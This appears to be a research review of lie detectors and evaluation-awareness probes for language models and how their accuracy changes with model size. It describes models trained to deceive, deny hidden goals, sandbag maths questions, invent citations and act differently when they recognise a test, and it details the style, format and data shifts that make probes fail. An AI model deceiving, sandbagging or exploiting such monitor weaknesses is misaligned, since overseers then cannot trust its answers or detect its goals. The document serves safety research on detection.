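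The probe also needs training data that matches the task. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on matching data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers on Llama and 1.9% on Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained probes on other datasets, one about models under pressure to lie and one of simple true and false statements. These probes wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers on Llama and 43% to 67% on Qwen. At the Qwen rates, the expensive labellers would have to review about half of all honest answers, which defeats the purpose of the detector. False positives also rose sharply when only the style of the answers changed, from prewritten text to the model's own.

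### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues kept the training of the subject model out of their comparison. Earlier work had found that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This could have meant that lies are harder to detect in more capable models, but a result from one model can't establish a trend, so Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

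Their test, Varied Deception, asks each trivia question once with a system prompt that encourages honesty and once with one that encourages lying, through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. This left about 5,000 test cases built from 128 prompts.

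They ran four detectors on every model:

- **The Apollo probe**, which averages over the tokens of the answer.
- **Did-You-Lie (DYL)**, a new probe that asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no. Unlike earlier probes that used follow-up questions, it also trains on conversations that contain the question.
- **Unrelated questions**, an older method that asks 50 yes-or-no questions with no connection to the lie. A classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
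- **A judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and its answer but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of at least 8 counts as a detection.

The researchers trained the first three detectors separately for each subject model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They compared balanced accuracy with a capability index that combines several benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the more capable model always has the higher accuracy and 0 if there is no relationship, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors. All four were statistically significant, but the significance tests somewhat overstate the evidence because models from the same family are not independent.

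The table shows ten of the models, from least to most capable.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo | DYL | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
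| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Of the 31 models, the Apollo probe averages 0.79 on the ten least capable and 0.88 on the eleven most capable. DYL's average rises from 0.76 to 0.87. These are solid gains, but individual models vary so much that the trend does not reliably predict the score on any one of them. DYL scores 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test, well below its median of 0.82.

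The trend also follows capability more closely than size. Qwen3.5 4B has an eighth as many parameters as the older Qwen3 32B, yet the Apollo probe, DYL and the unrelated questions all do better on it, and the judge does equally well. Within a family, the effect of size can even go in opposite directions for different detectors. In Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improves with each step up in size, from 0.79 to 0.95, while DYL does worse on the largest model than on the smallest.

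Whether a model writes out its reasoning explains part of the judge's upward trend. The judge scores 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and the two Gemma 3 models, which don't write it out, and at least 0.85 on all but one of the other models with an index score. These three models are among the least capable on the index, so the judge's scores would rise with capability even if it were equally good on every model that does write out its reasoning.

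Greater knowledge can't easily explain the other detectors' gains, because every model was tested only on questions it could answer. If anything, this filter should favour the less capable models, since it left them only the questions that were easy for them. Some role-playing prompts may still lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief temporarily, in which case it isn't lying. Because of this weakness, Cooney and colleagues recommend Varied Deception mainly for comparing detectors with each other.

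### Lies learned in training

Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then act against their users. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. Wen and colleagues later found the same kind of probe ineffective on a more realistic model that had learned to mislead because its reward signal was flawed. Based on that result, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

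Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes both prompted and trained-in lies. Activation probes and the unrelated-questions method were both near chance in many of its settings. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. One part of the benchmark pressures models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses, it disagreed in 34% of the cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If all the disputed labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77.

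Cooney and colleagues set out to build a test with better evidence of belief. They wrote seven secrets as system prompts, such as that the user is female, or that the model should get maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages. They then took these steps for each secret:

1. Claude writes about 2,000 questions, some that should bring out the hidden behaviour and some that shouldn't.
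2. The original model answers them with the secret in its system prompt. Its written reasoning refers to the secret, but its answers deny it.
3. GPT-5.5 makes small edits so that the transcripts fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
4. The researchers delete the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the transcripts, so that it has to carry the secret in its weights.

They did this with two 27-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough to be useful, which left 13 model organisms (models trained to have a known bad behaviour). To test the detectors, they asked each organism about its secret and about similar things it had no reason to lie about, such as the user's age.

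To check for the belief, they discarded any lie in a test if the written reasoning behind it showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tried tasks unlike the training data that involve the secret only indirectly, such as translating the user's words into French. The organisms with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. An older organism, trained by others to believe that the user is female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

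The table gives medians for the detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities, first for lies on instruction and then for trained-in lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained in | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

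The Apollo probe and DYL perform equally well on the organisms by AUROC, but by balanced accuracy the Apollo probe is close to useless while DYL keeps some of its signal. Much of the difference must therefore come from the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary instructions. Assuming normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best possible threshold, so the Apollo probe's 0.52 understates how much signal it has. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 is far too low to settle whether a model is lying.

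The judge did much better on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. We therefore can't infer from this figure how well a judge would do on a model that kept its secret out of its reasoning, or whether written reasoning will stay as informative in larger models.

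### Was training to blame?

The organisms' lies differ from trivia lies in subject as well as origin. An organism hides something about itself, its user or its own behaviour, while a model in Varied Deception answers falsely when asked, for example, which city hosted a sporting event. To separate these two differences, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secrets in the system prompt of the original Qwen3.5 27B, with no fine-tuning. Its lies were then much the same as those of the gender organisms, but came from a prompt instead of training.

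The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also failed on these prompted lies, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. Their AUROCs were about 0.68, far below their scores on trivia. They couldn't detect this type of lie even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason they failed on the gender organisms. DYL kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the prompted version, so its drop on the organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning.

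For two of the three detectors, the control indicates that the fall from 0.85 to about 0.50 mainly shows that a detector tuned on lies about trivia doesn't carry over to lies about a secret, whether the lies are prompted or trained in. The fall therefore doesn't prove that probes can't detect trained-in lies. The control covers only the two gender secrets on one model.

### A stronger probe on the same organisms

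*Telling FIBS* retested the seven organisms based on Qwen3.6 27B with a much better-trained detector. The training set has 163,016 conversations, and in almost all of them the text itself shows whether the last answer is false. The best-performing design for this comparison, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. With the organism's written reasoning left in, the probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for DYL.

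The better result comes from several changes. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same large dataset reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers tested, so the more elaborate design accounts for at least 0.09 of the gain. The rest could come from the larger dataset, the choice of questions or other differences between the two studies.

A harder version of the test removed the written reasoning, where the secret often appears explicitly, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The table gives the axial probe's results. Bird Labs is an eighth organism, which the FAR.AI team trained themselves.

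| Organism | What it does and denies | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Steers users away from requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Contextual optimism | Overpraises work by apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invented citations | Makes up references on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | Presents itself as better than rival models | 0.90 | 17% |
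| Gender (female) | Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Gender (male) | Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Maths | Gets maths questions wrong in English | 0.63 | 5% |
| Bird Labs | Promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers | 1.00 | 94% |

The probe's median AUROC is 0.91, much better than Cooney and colleagues' results suggested was possible. But at a 2% false positive rate, it catches only about 40% of lies in the median organism, and 17% for self-promotion despite an AUROC of 0.90 there. A much simpler method, which needs no probe, has the same median AUROC. It compares the probabilities that the model itself gives to "yes" and "no" after the question about truthfulness.

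The probe's failure on the maths organism may be due to the test. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it was trained to underperform, whereas the others write that they know or do something. It may not represent its behaviour internally when it is simply asked about it. When the researchers first had it answer a maths question, so that the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. AUROC also rose for the seven other organisms, mostly by less.

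The Bird Labs model provides the most direct evidence that a probe can respond to more than the wording of an answer. Its system prompt states whether the user is on the business tier or the free tier. The model promotes the company on the business tier and behaves like the original model on the free tier. It denies having a hidden goal on both, so the same denial is a lie on the business tier and honest on the free tier. The probe separated the business-tier lies from honest answers almost perfectly. At the threshold that caught 94% of those lies, it flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials.

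This result complicates safety audits, because a model might hold a harmful goal only in certain situations, and an audit that never creates one of them would have nothing to detect.

### Do trained-in lies get easier to detect with size?

Cooney and colleagues' model organisms all have 27 billion parameters, so they can't show a trend with size. The upward trend across 31 models applies only to lies that models were instructed to tell. *Telling FIBS* has the closest thing to a size comparison for trained-in falsehoods. It uses 90 politically sensitive questions to which models developed in China often give the Chinese government's version of events. These falsehoods come from ordinary commercial training, not from models built as a test.

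On Qwen3.5 2B, the four probe designs had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80. On the 9-billion-parameter model and the three larger ones, up to 397 billion, they scored at least 0.98. Detection seems to improve sharply somewhere between 2 and 9 billion parameters, after which scores are too close to the maximum of 1 to show any further change.

The labels are weaker than those for the organisms. A Claude model judged how deceptive each answer was, and the researchers kept only the clearest cases at either end, discarding 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Each model's honest answers came from between 2 and 22 questions, so a probe might partly be detecting the topic. No separate check confirmed that a model knew the truth each time it gave the official version, although many of the models' true answers suggest that they often did. The jump after 2 billion parameters could mean that lies become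 easier to detect, or that the smallest model believes more of what it says.

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, used a very different test and found the opposite trend. They prompted some models and fine-tuned others to conceal a topic, such as athletes, unless the user gave a password. They then had the models write short stories on unrelated subjects, and used a text classifier to predict from the stories whether a model was concealing anything.

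The classifier reliably recognised fine-tuned concealment in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but prompted concealment became harder to recognise as the models grew. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier was no better than chance, even though it was trained on data from the same model it was judging. Replacing it with a classifier of up to 70 billion parameters made no difference.

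In this study, trained-in concealment was easier to detect than prompted concealment, which seems to contradict Cooney and colleagues. The likely reason is that the classifier was detecting damage from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models wrote less fluent and more repetitive stories, averaging 228 distinct three-word sequences compared with 314 for the prompted models. More careful training might not cause this damage.

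The decline for prompted concealment is also less worrying because none of the stories contained a lie, since nobody had asked about the hidden topic. A model that follows instructions perfectly would write the same story whether or not its prompt told it to avoid discussing athletes, so the text would contain no sign of the instruction. Larger models may be better at ignoring an instruction that doesn't apply. The result is a good reason not to rely on text alone when auditing a model for hidden knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether activations would reveal a lie.

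A proper test would train the same secret into several sizes of one model family and run the same detectors on each. It would also have to measure how strongly each model holds the belief, because that can vary even at a fixed size, as it did between the gender organisms on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. If larger models absorb a secret more firmly, their lies could become easier to detect simply because more of their denials are lies.

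## Checking whether a trend survives new data and more models

A trend in detectability can change when the test data or the set of models changes. Deception probes on Gemma 3 performed equally well at every model size at first, but when the writing style changed, they did far worse on the largest model. Training the probes on more styles removed the difference. One study found that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose steadily with model size, but another study of different models found no steady rise.

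### Gemma 3 in eight writing styles

Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, an ACL 2026 workshop paper. In the main dataset, the models answer factual questions under a system prompt that asks for either honest or deliberately false answers. Kumar recorded the activations at the last token of each answer, trained a logistic regression probe at every layer, and chose the best layer on validation data. The AUROCs were 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, from the smallest model to the largest.

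Kumar next tested the same probes on answers written in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The 27-billion-parameter model, which had the highest score on neutral text, now had the lowest. Kumar then retrained the probes for two of the models on neutral answers plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The table gives mean AUROC.

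| Training data | Test data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral | Eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Neutral and four styles | Four new styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

A probe whose mean score across eight styles is 0.485, close to chance, may still score far from chance on individual styles. Four styles at 0.90 and four at 0.07 would give the same mean, and the signal would be strong in all eight but reversed in four. A study like this should therefore report each style separately.

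### Is the fall with size an artefact?

Kumar concludes that the training data, not scale, caused the fall. The retraining does rule out one worrying explanation, that the largest model has no signal a linear probe can use across styles, since one successful probe on that model shows that such a signal exists.

Two retrained sizes are not enough to show how robustness changes with size once the training data is varied. Both scores are close to the maximum, where AUROC changes little, and the models with 1 and 12 billion parameters might behave differently. The scores before and after retraining are also slightly mismatched, because the first averages eight styles and the second only four, but the recovery is so large that this mismatch probably explains little of it.

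Calling the trend an artefact would also mislead a team that has only neutral examples, because its detector really would be less reliable on the larger model. When probes for both models were trained on the same narrow data, the larger model's probe failed much more badly. It is more accurate to say that the effect of size depends on how varied the training data is.

The choice of layer might explain some of the difference too. When nearly every probe scores close to 1.0 on neutral text, tiny differences in score determine which layer is chosen. The chosen layer was 97% of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model but 44% of the way through the largest. If probes on late layers work better when the style changes, the effect of layer depth would look like an effect of model size. Testing every layer on the styled answers would settle this.

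### What the probes were detecting

When told to lie, the models sometimes gave the right answer anyway. Kumar estimates that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not be deceptive at all. That should have lowered the scores of a true lie detector. Suppose a probe detects every false answer but can't tell a true answer given under a lying prompt from an honest one. If m is the share of "deceptive" answers that are really true, then:

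AUROC = (1 − m) · 1 + m · 0.5 = 1 − m/2

A probe that ranked the real lies perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.855 if 29% of the labels were wrong and 0.795 if 41% were. The actual probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have been detecting something that true and false answers under a lying prompt have in common. The obvious candidate is the prompt's instruction to lie. Kumar accepts that the probes can't distinguish a successful lie from a failed one.

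The flat line on neutral text shows that even the smallest model registers an instruction to lie, which is not surprising. The fall when the style changes may only show that this signal is harder to find when a style instruction is also present. Neither result gives much evidence about whether lies themselves become easier or harder to detect as models get larger.

### One direction or several

Kumar also asked whether deception corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations, and wrote down in advance what results to expect under each possible answer. If one direction covered all deception, a probe trained on any one dataset should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others. The other datasets were role-playing scenarios and MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they appear to believe.

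One test used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A probe limited to the first component had an AUROC between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model. With five components, the AUROC exceeded 0.90 for every model, and with fifty it was at least 0.994. Kumar takes this as evidence against the signal lying along a single direction.

The test with fifty components is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe combines the components into a single number and so still uses one direction in the full activation space. The test shows that this direction is not the one along which activations vary most. The original probes also used one direction each, and they scored almost perfectly.

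The transfer tests are more convincing. Probes did badly when Kumar moved them between datasets, and the choice of layer explained little of the drop. Retraining a probe on its original dataset at the layer that worked best for the new dataset lowered AUROC by 0.048 on the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 on the largest. That left gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 unexplained. Each dataset seems to have its own direction, as the hallucination datasets did.

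Kumar also ruled out the possibility that the probes measure uncertainty. The probes' scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with the entropy of the model's provisional predictions, and removing the part of the scores that entropy explains lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Probes that rank lies the wrong way round

A probe can do worse than guessing on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A 2026 study took answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, which Apollo Research had released with its own probe, and ran them through five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trained a separate probe for each model on each of three datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset. Across the 30 combinations in which a probe was tested on a different dataset, the average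 was 0.468, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to 0.73–0.84. But a team would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that it should reverse them, and it could use those examples to train a better probe.

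The same test shows that a trend on one dataset can be a poor guide to results on another. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, AUROC on new examples of role-playing, the familiar kind of data, rose from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936. On sandbagging, which was unfamiliar, the same models scored 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157. Scores below 0.5 mean the examples were ranked backwards more often than correctly, and the largest model had the lowest score on sandbagging despite having the highest on role-playing.

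Some of the reversal comes from how the probe combines tokens. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, averaging over the last four tokens instead of the whole answer raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.221, which is below chance (0.5), to 0.577, which is above chance but still too low for a useful detector. The sandbagging answers follow a structured multiple-choice format while the role-playing ones are free dialogue, so an average over the whole answer may pick up the difference in format.

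### The wording of the training prompts

Many deception probes, including Apollo's, are trained using a pair of contrasting instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, measured how much the choice of this pair matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, tokens and layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%.

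These shares depend on which options the experiment included. The three layers were all between about half and three-quarters of the way through the model, so a wider range could have made the layer matter more. The share for tokens was also small, whereas averaging had a large effect in the sandbagging test, which moved probes between two very different formats.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. On MASK questions whose answers the model knows, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. The model and layer stayed the same, so changing the pair's wording was enough to correct the direction of the ranking. On sandbagging, the best pair raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657.

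The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset by its score on that dataset. They also trained probes directly on each evaluation dataset, and nine out of ten of these scored at least 0.993. The signal was therefore present in almost every dataset, and the low scores came from training on text that didn't match the test data.

One pair of instructions may suit some models better than others. If a study uses a single pair at every model size, readers can't tell whether a trend comes from this or from a change in how detectable deception is. No one seems to have repeated the 2,000-probe experiment at several sizes. Until someone does, a trend found with one pair is weak evidence about the trend for any other pair.

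### Separating truth from what usually goes with it

In Kumar's main dataset, the system prompt alone reveals whether an answer will count as deceptive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test without this clue. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, about half given as the ordinary assistant and the rest as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When they placed both true and false answers under the same character's prompt, many of the eight earlier probes they tested could no longer separate true answers from false ones.

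To find out why, they made three smaller datasets in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually more probable than false ones. Here, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt says that a character privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
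- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer follows this instruction, and the true one uses round brackets.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers' own linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three, so the failures don't come from a limit of linear probes.

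A confounder of this kind could easily create a trend. Larger models usually follow instructions more reliably, so a probe that actually detects compliance could seem to get better at detecting lies as models grow. Von Klinski and colleagues can't tell whether this happens, because their three models come from different generations and families and range only from 27 to 70 billion parameters. Anyone with a family of models could check by running the three tests at every size.

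### A power law for evaluation awareness

Safety tests are informative only if models behave the same way in use as they do when tested. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during that test. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of this recognition in models' activations and examined whether those signs become stronger in larger models.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that they do. The study used an existing recipe:

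1. Take 203 pairs of short prompts, in which one of each pair suggests a test and the other suggests real use.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activations for one kind from those for the other. The difference is the probe's direction.
3. Run 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset through the model, half of them typical of tests and half of real use. Score each one by how far its activations lie along the direction, averaged over tokens.
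4. Calculate the AUROC at every layer and keep the best result.

The study measures awareness by the distance of this AUROC from 0.5, and reports that the distance follows a power law in the number of parameters, N:

distance = a · N^b

Here a and b are constants, and a positive b means awareness grows with model size. The study covers 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concludes that size matters more than model family.

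The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. The paper names only ten models in the four families behind the trend: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, two of Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS. A line can be drawn through any two points, so only the Gemma 3 results give any evidence about the shape of the curve. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, since the distance can't exceed 0.5.

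Chaudhary and colleagues left out a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, in which awareness did not rise with size. They suspected that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions, and pointed to unusual patterns across its layers. But they kept the largest Gemma 3 model, even though its best result came at layer 3, close to layer 2 for the largest Qwen. Their claim that awareness rises with size across families therefore covers only the four families they kept.

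If a probe is scored by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, an AUROC of 0.25 counts the same as one of 0.75, even though 0.25 means the probe ranks prompts the wrong way round. Taking the best score across layers then favours any layer far from 0.5 in either direction, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from.

### More sizes in each family

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied almost the same method to 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek built the probes from the same prompts and evaluated them on the same 400 test prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test, a question that guessing would get right half the time.

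| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |
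| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 52% |

Awareness falls steadily as model size increases in Gemma 2, but rises and falls with size in Qwen. The smallest Llama has the highest score of all. With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be sampling noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is much too large for that.

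Manek also tested the suspicion that Qwen had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a test question, none of the models came close to reproducing the rest, and the test questions were less predictable to all of them than comparable text. Simple memorisation of this benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen's results, although the models may have been trained on text about AI testing in general.

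These results refute the claim that a power law holds in every family, but not the rise in Gemma 3, which Manek didn't test. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studies tested, and both found that awareness does not rise steadily in it.

### Repeating the recipe again

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of probe on 36 model variants, using part of the same test set. Their results partly support and partly contradict both earlier studies.

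In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, AUROC rose from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion, as Chaudhary and colleagues' trend predicts. In the base versions, it rose from 0.761 to 0.773, then fell to 0.696. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models scored 0.860 and 0.696, very close to Manek's figures. But Gemma 2's AUROC rose between 2 and 9 billion parameters, where Manek found a fall of almost 0.10. It increased from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned models and from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base ones.

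The best layer for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was near the end of the model in Manek's test but at layer 4 in the test by Nayan and colleagues. Small differences in procedure can evidently change both the size of the signal and where it appears to be, even with the same model and nearly the same data.

That is a problem for Manek's other main finding, that the signal moves from late layers to early ones as models grow. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the testing context more abstractly and from the start. A signal in the first or second layer seems more likely to come from individual words or formatting, because the model has barely begun to combine tokens there.

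The best layer may also be too unstable to support either interpretation. The Qwen3 models in the study by Nayan and colleagues can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Switching reasoning on moved the best layer of the 14-billion-parameter model from 33 to 6, out of 39, while its AUROC changed only from 0.684 to 0.696. If two distant layers have nearly the same score, a tiny change can determine which one scores higher.

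The tokens a probe reads also affect the result. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. On the largest, Nemotron 49B, a probe that read only the last token had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but was near chance in later ones. A probe that averaged over all tokens also worked in the middle layers, so testing only the last token would have wrongly suggested that the signal disappears after the early layers.

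Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, and a control with random directions suggested that this was not a general property of activations. They also followed two Olmo 3 models through training. The signal was present in the base models, became clearly stronger after the first stage of fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same.

Fine-tuning matters more than size when models classify whether a conversation is a test. Nayan and colleagues found that AUROC on this task rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. This is another reason to analyse base and instruction-tuned models separately.

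### Reading the format instead of the situation

Test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while real users write loosely and sometimes badly. A probe could use these differences to separate test prompts from ordinary ones perfectly without detecting anything about testing.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether probes for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B were responding to the format of the prompt. Devbunova trained the first probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages of similar length. It flagged 98.8% of these benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary messages. When another model rewrote ordinary messages as benchmark questions, without mentioning a test, the probe flagged 94.5% of them. Rewriting messages in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost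 no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and 100% of the conversational test prompts, all of which the first probe had missed. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label.

That conclusion may be too favourable. The second probe's success is much weaker evidence than the first probe's failure. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and nobody would recognise them as tests from the text alone, so a probe that finds all of them has probably learned what that dataset looks like. The training and test examples also came from the same four sources, so the second probe could have succeeded by recognising the sources.

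The probes in the scaling studies were trained on different prompts, so this failure may not apply to them. Nayan and colleagues tested their own probes on Devbunova's prompts, so we can check whether the trends survive. The table gives the best AUROC for instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Original test | Format controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.687 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.707 | 0.718 |
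| Gemma 3 1B | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.810 | 0.728 |

The probes still pick up some signal, so they don't rely entirely on format. But scores no longer rise with size in Gemma 3, the family that contributes most to the power law, and its smallest model now scores highest. In Gemma 2, the difference between the two sizes gets larger. Whether awareness rises with size therefore depends on the test prompts, and changing them has opposite effects on the two Gemma generations.

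Another result suggests that the trends in all three studies may reflect changes in how well a direction learned from one set of prompts carries over to another, rather than changes in the strength of the signal. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for Gemma 2 9B directly on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. It had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts, compared with 0.707 for the direction taken from the 203 pairs, and it stayed above 0.98 when the researchers reworded the prompts in ways that reduced the model's own accuracy. A probe could therefore tell the two kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly, whatever the difference between them was. The 0.707 mainly measures how well a direction learned from one small set of artificial prompts works on another set.

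### Checks for a claimed trend

Even after a sound comparison of model sizes on one dataset, a trend needs further checks. The checks below address the ways these trends changed or disappeared.

1. **Decide in advance what would count against the trend.** Set the measure, the models and the expected direction before testing. If a family has to be left out, show the result with and without it.
2. **Refit without each model, and then without each family.** A slope that changes sign when one of them goes is a fact about that model or family. The rise in near-shift detection in LLaMA, more than half of which came from its largest model, would need this check.
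3. **Change the style and format at every size.** First keep the probes as they are, to see how the current detector would cope. Then train on some of the variations and test on the others, to see what better data could achieve. The two curves may slope in opposite directions, and a team needs both.
4. **Move the probe to other datasets and keep the sign.** Fix which direction means "bad" on the training data. Report an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.2, since a detector that ranks cases backwards is worse than none.
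5. **Repeat with several instruction pairs and more than one way of combining tokens.** If the order of the model sizes changes, the result depends on the recipe.
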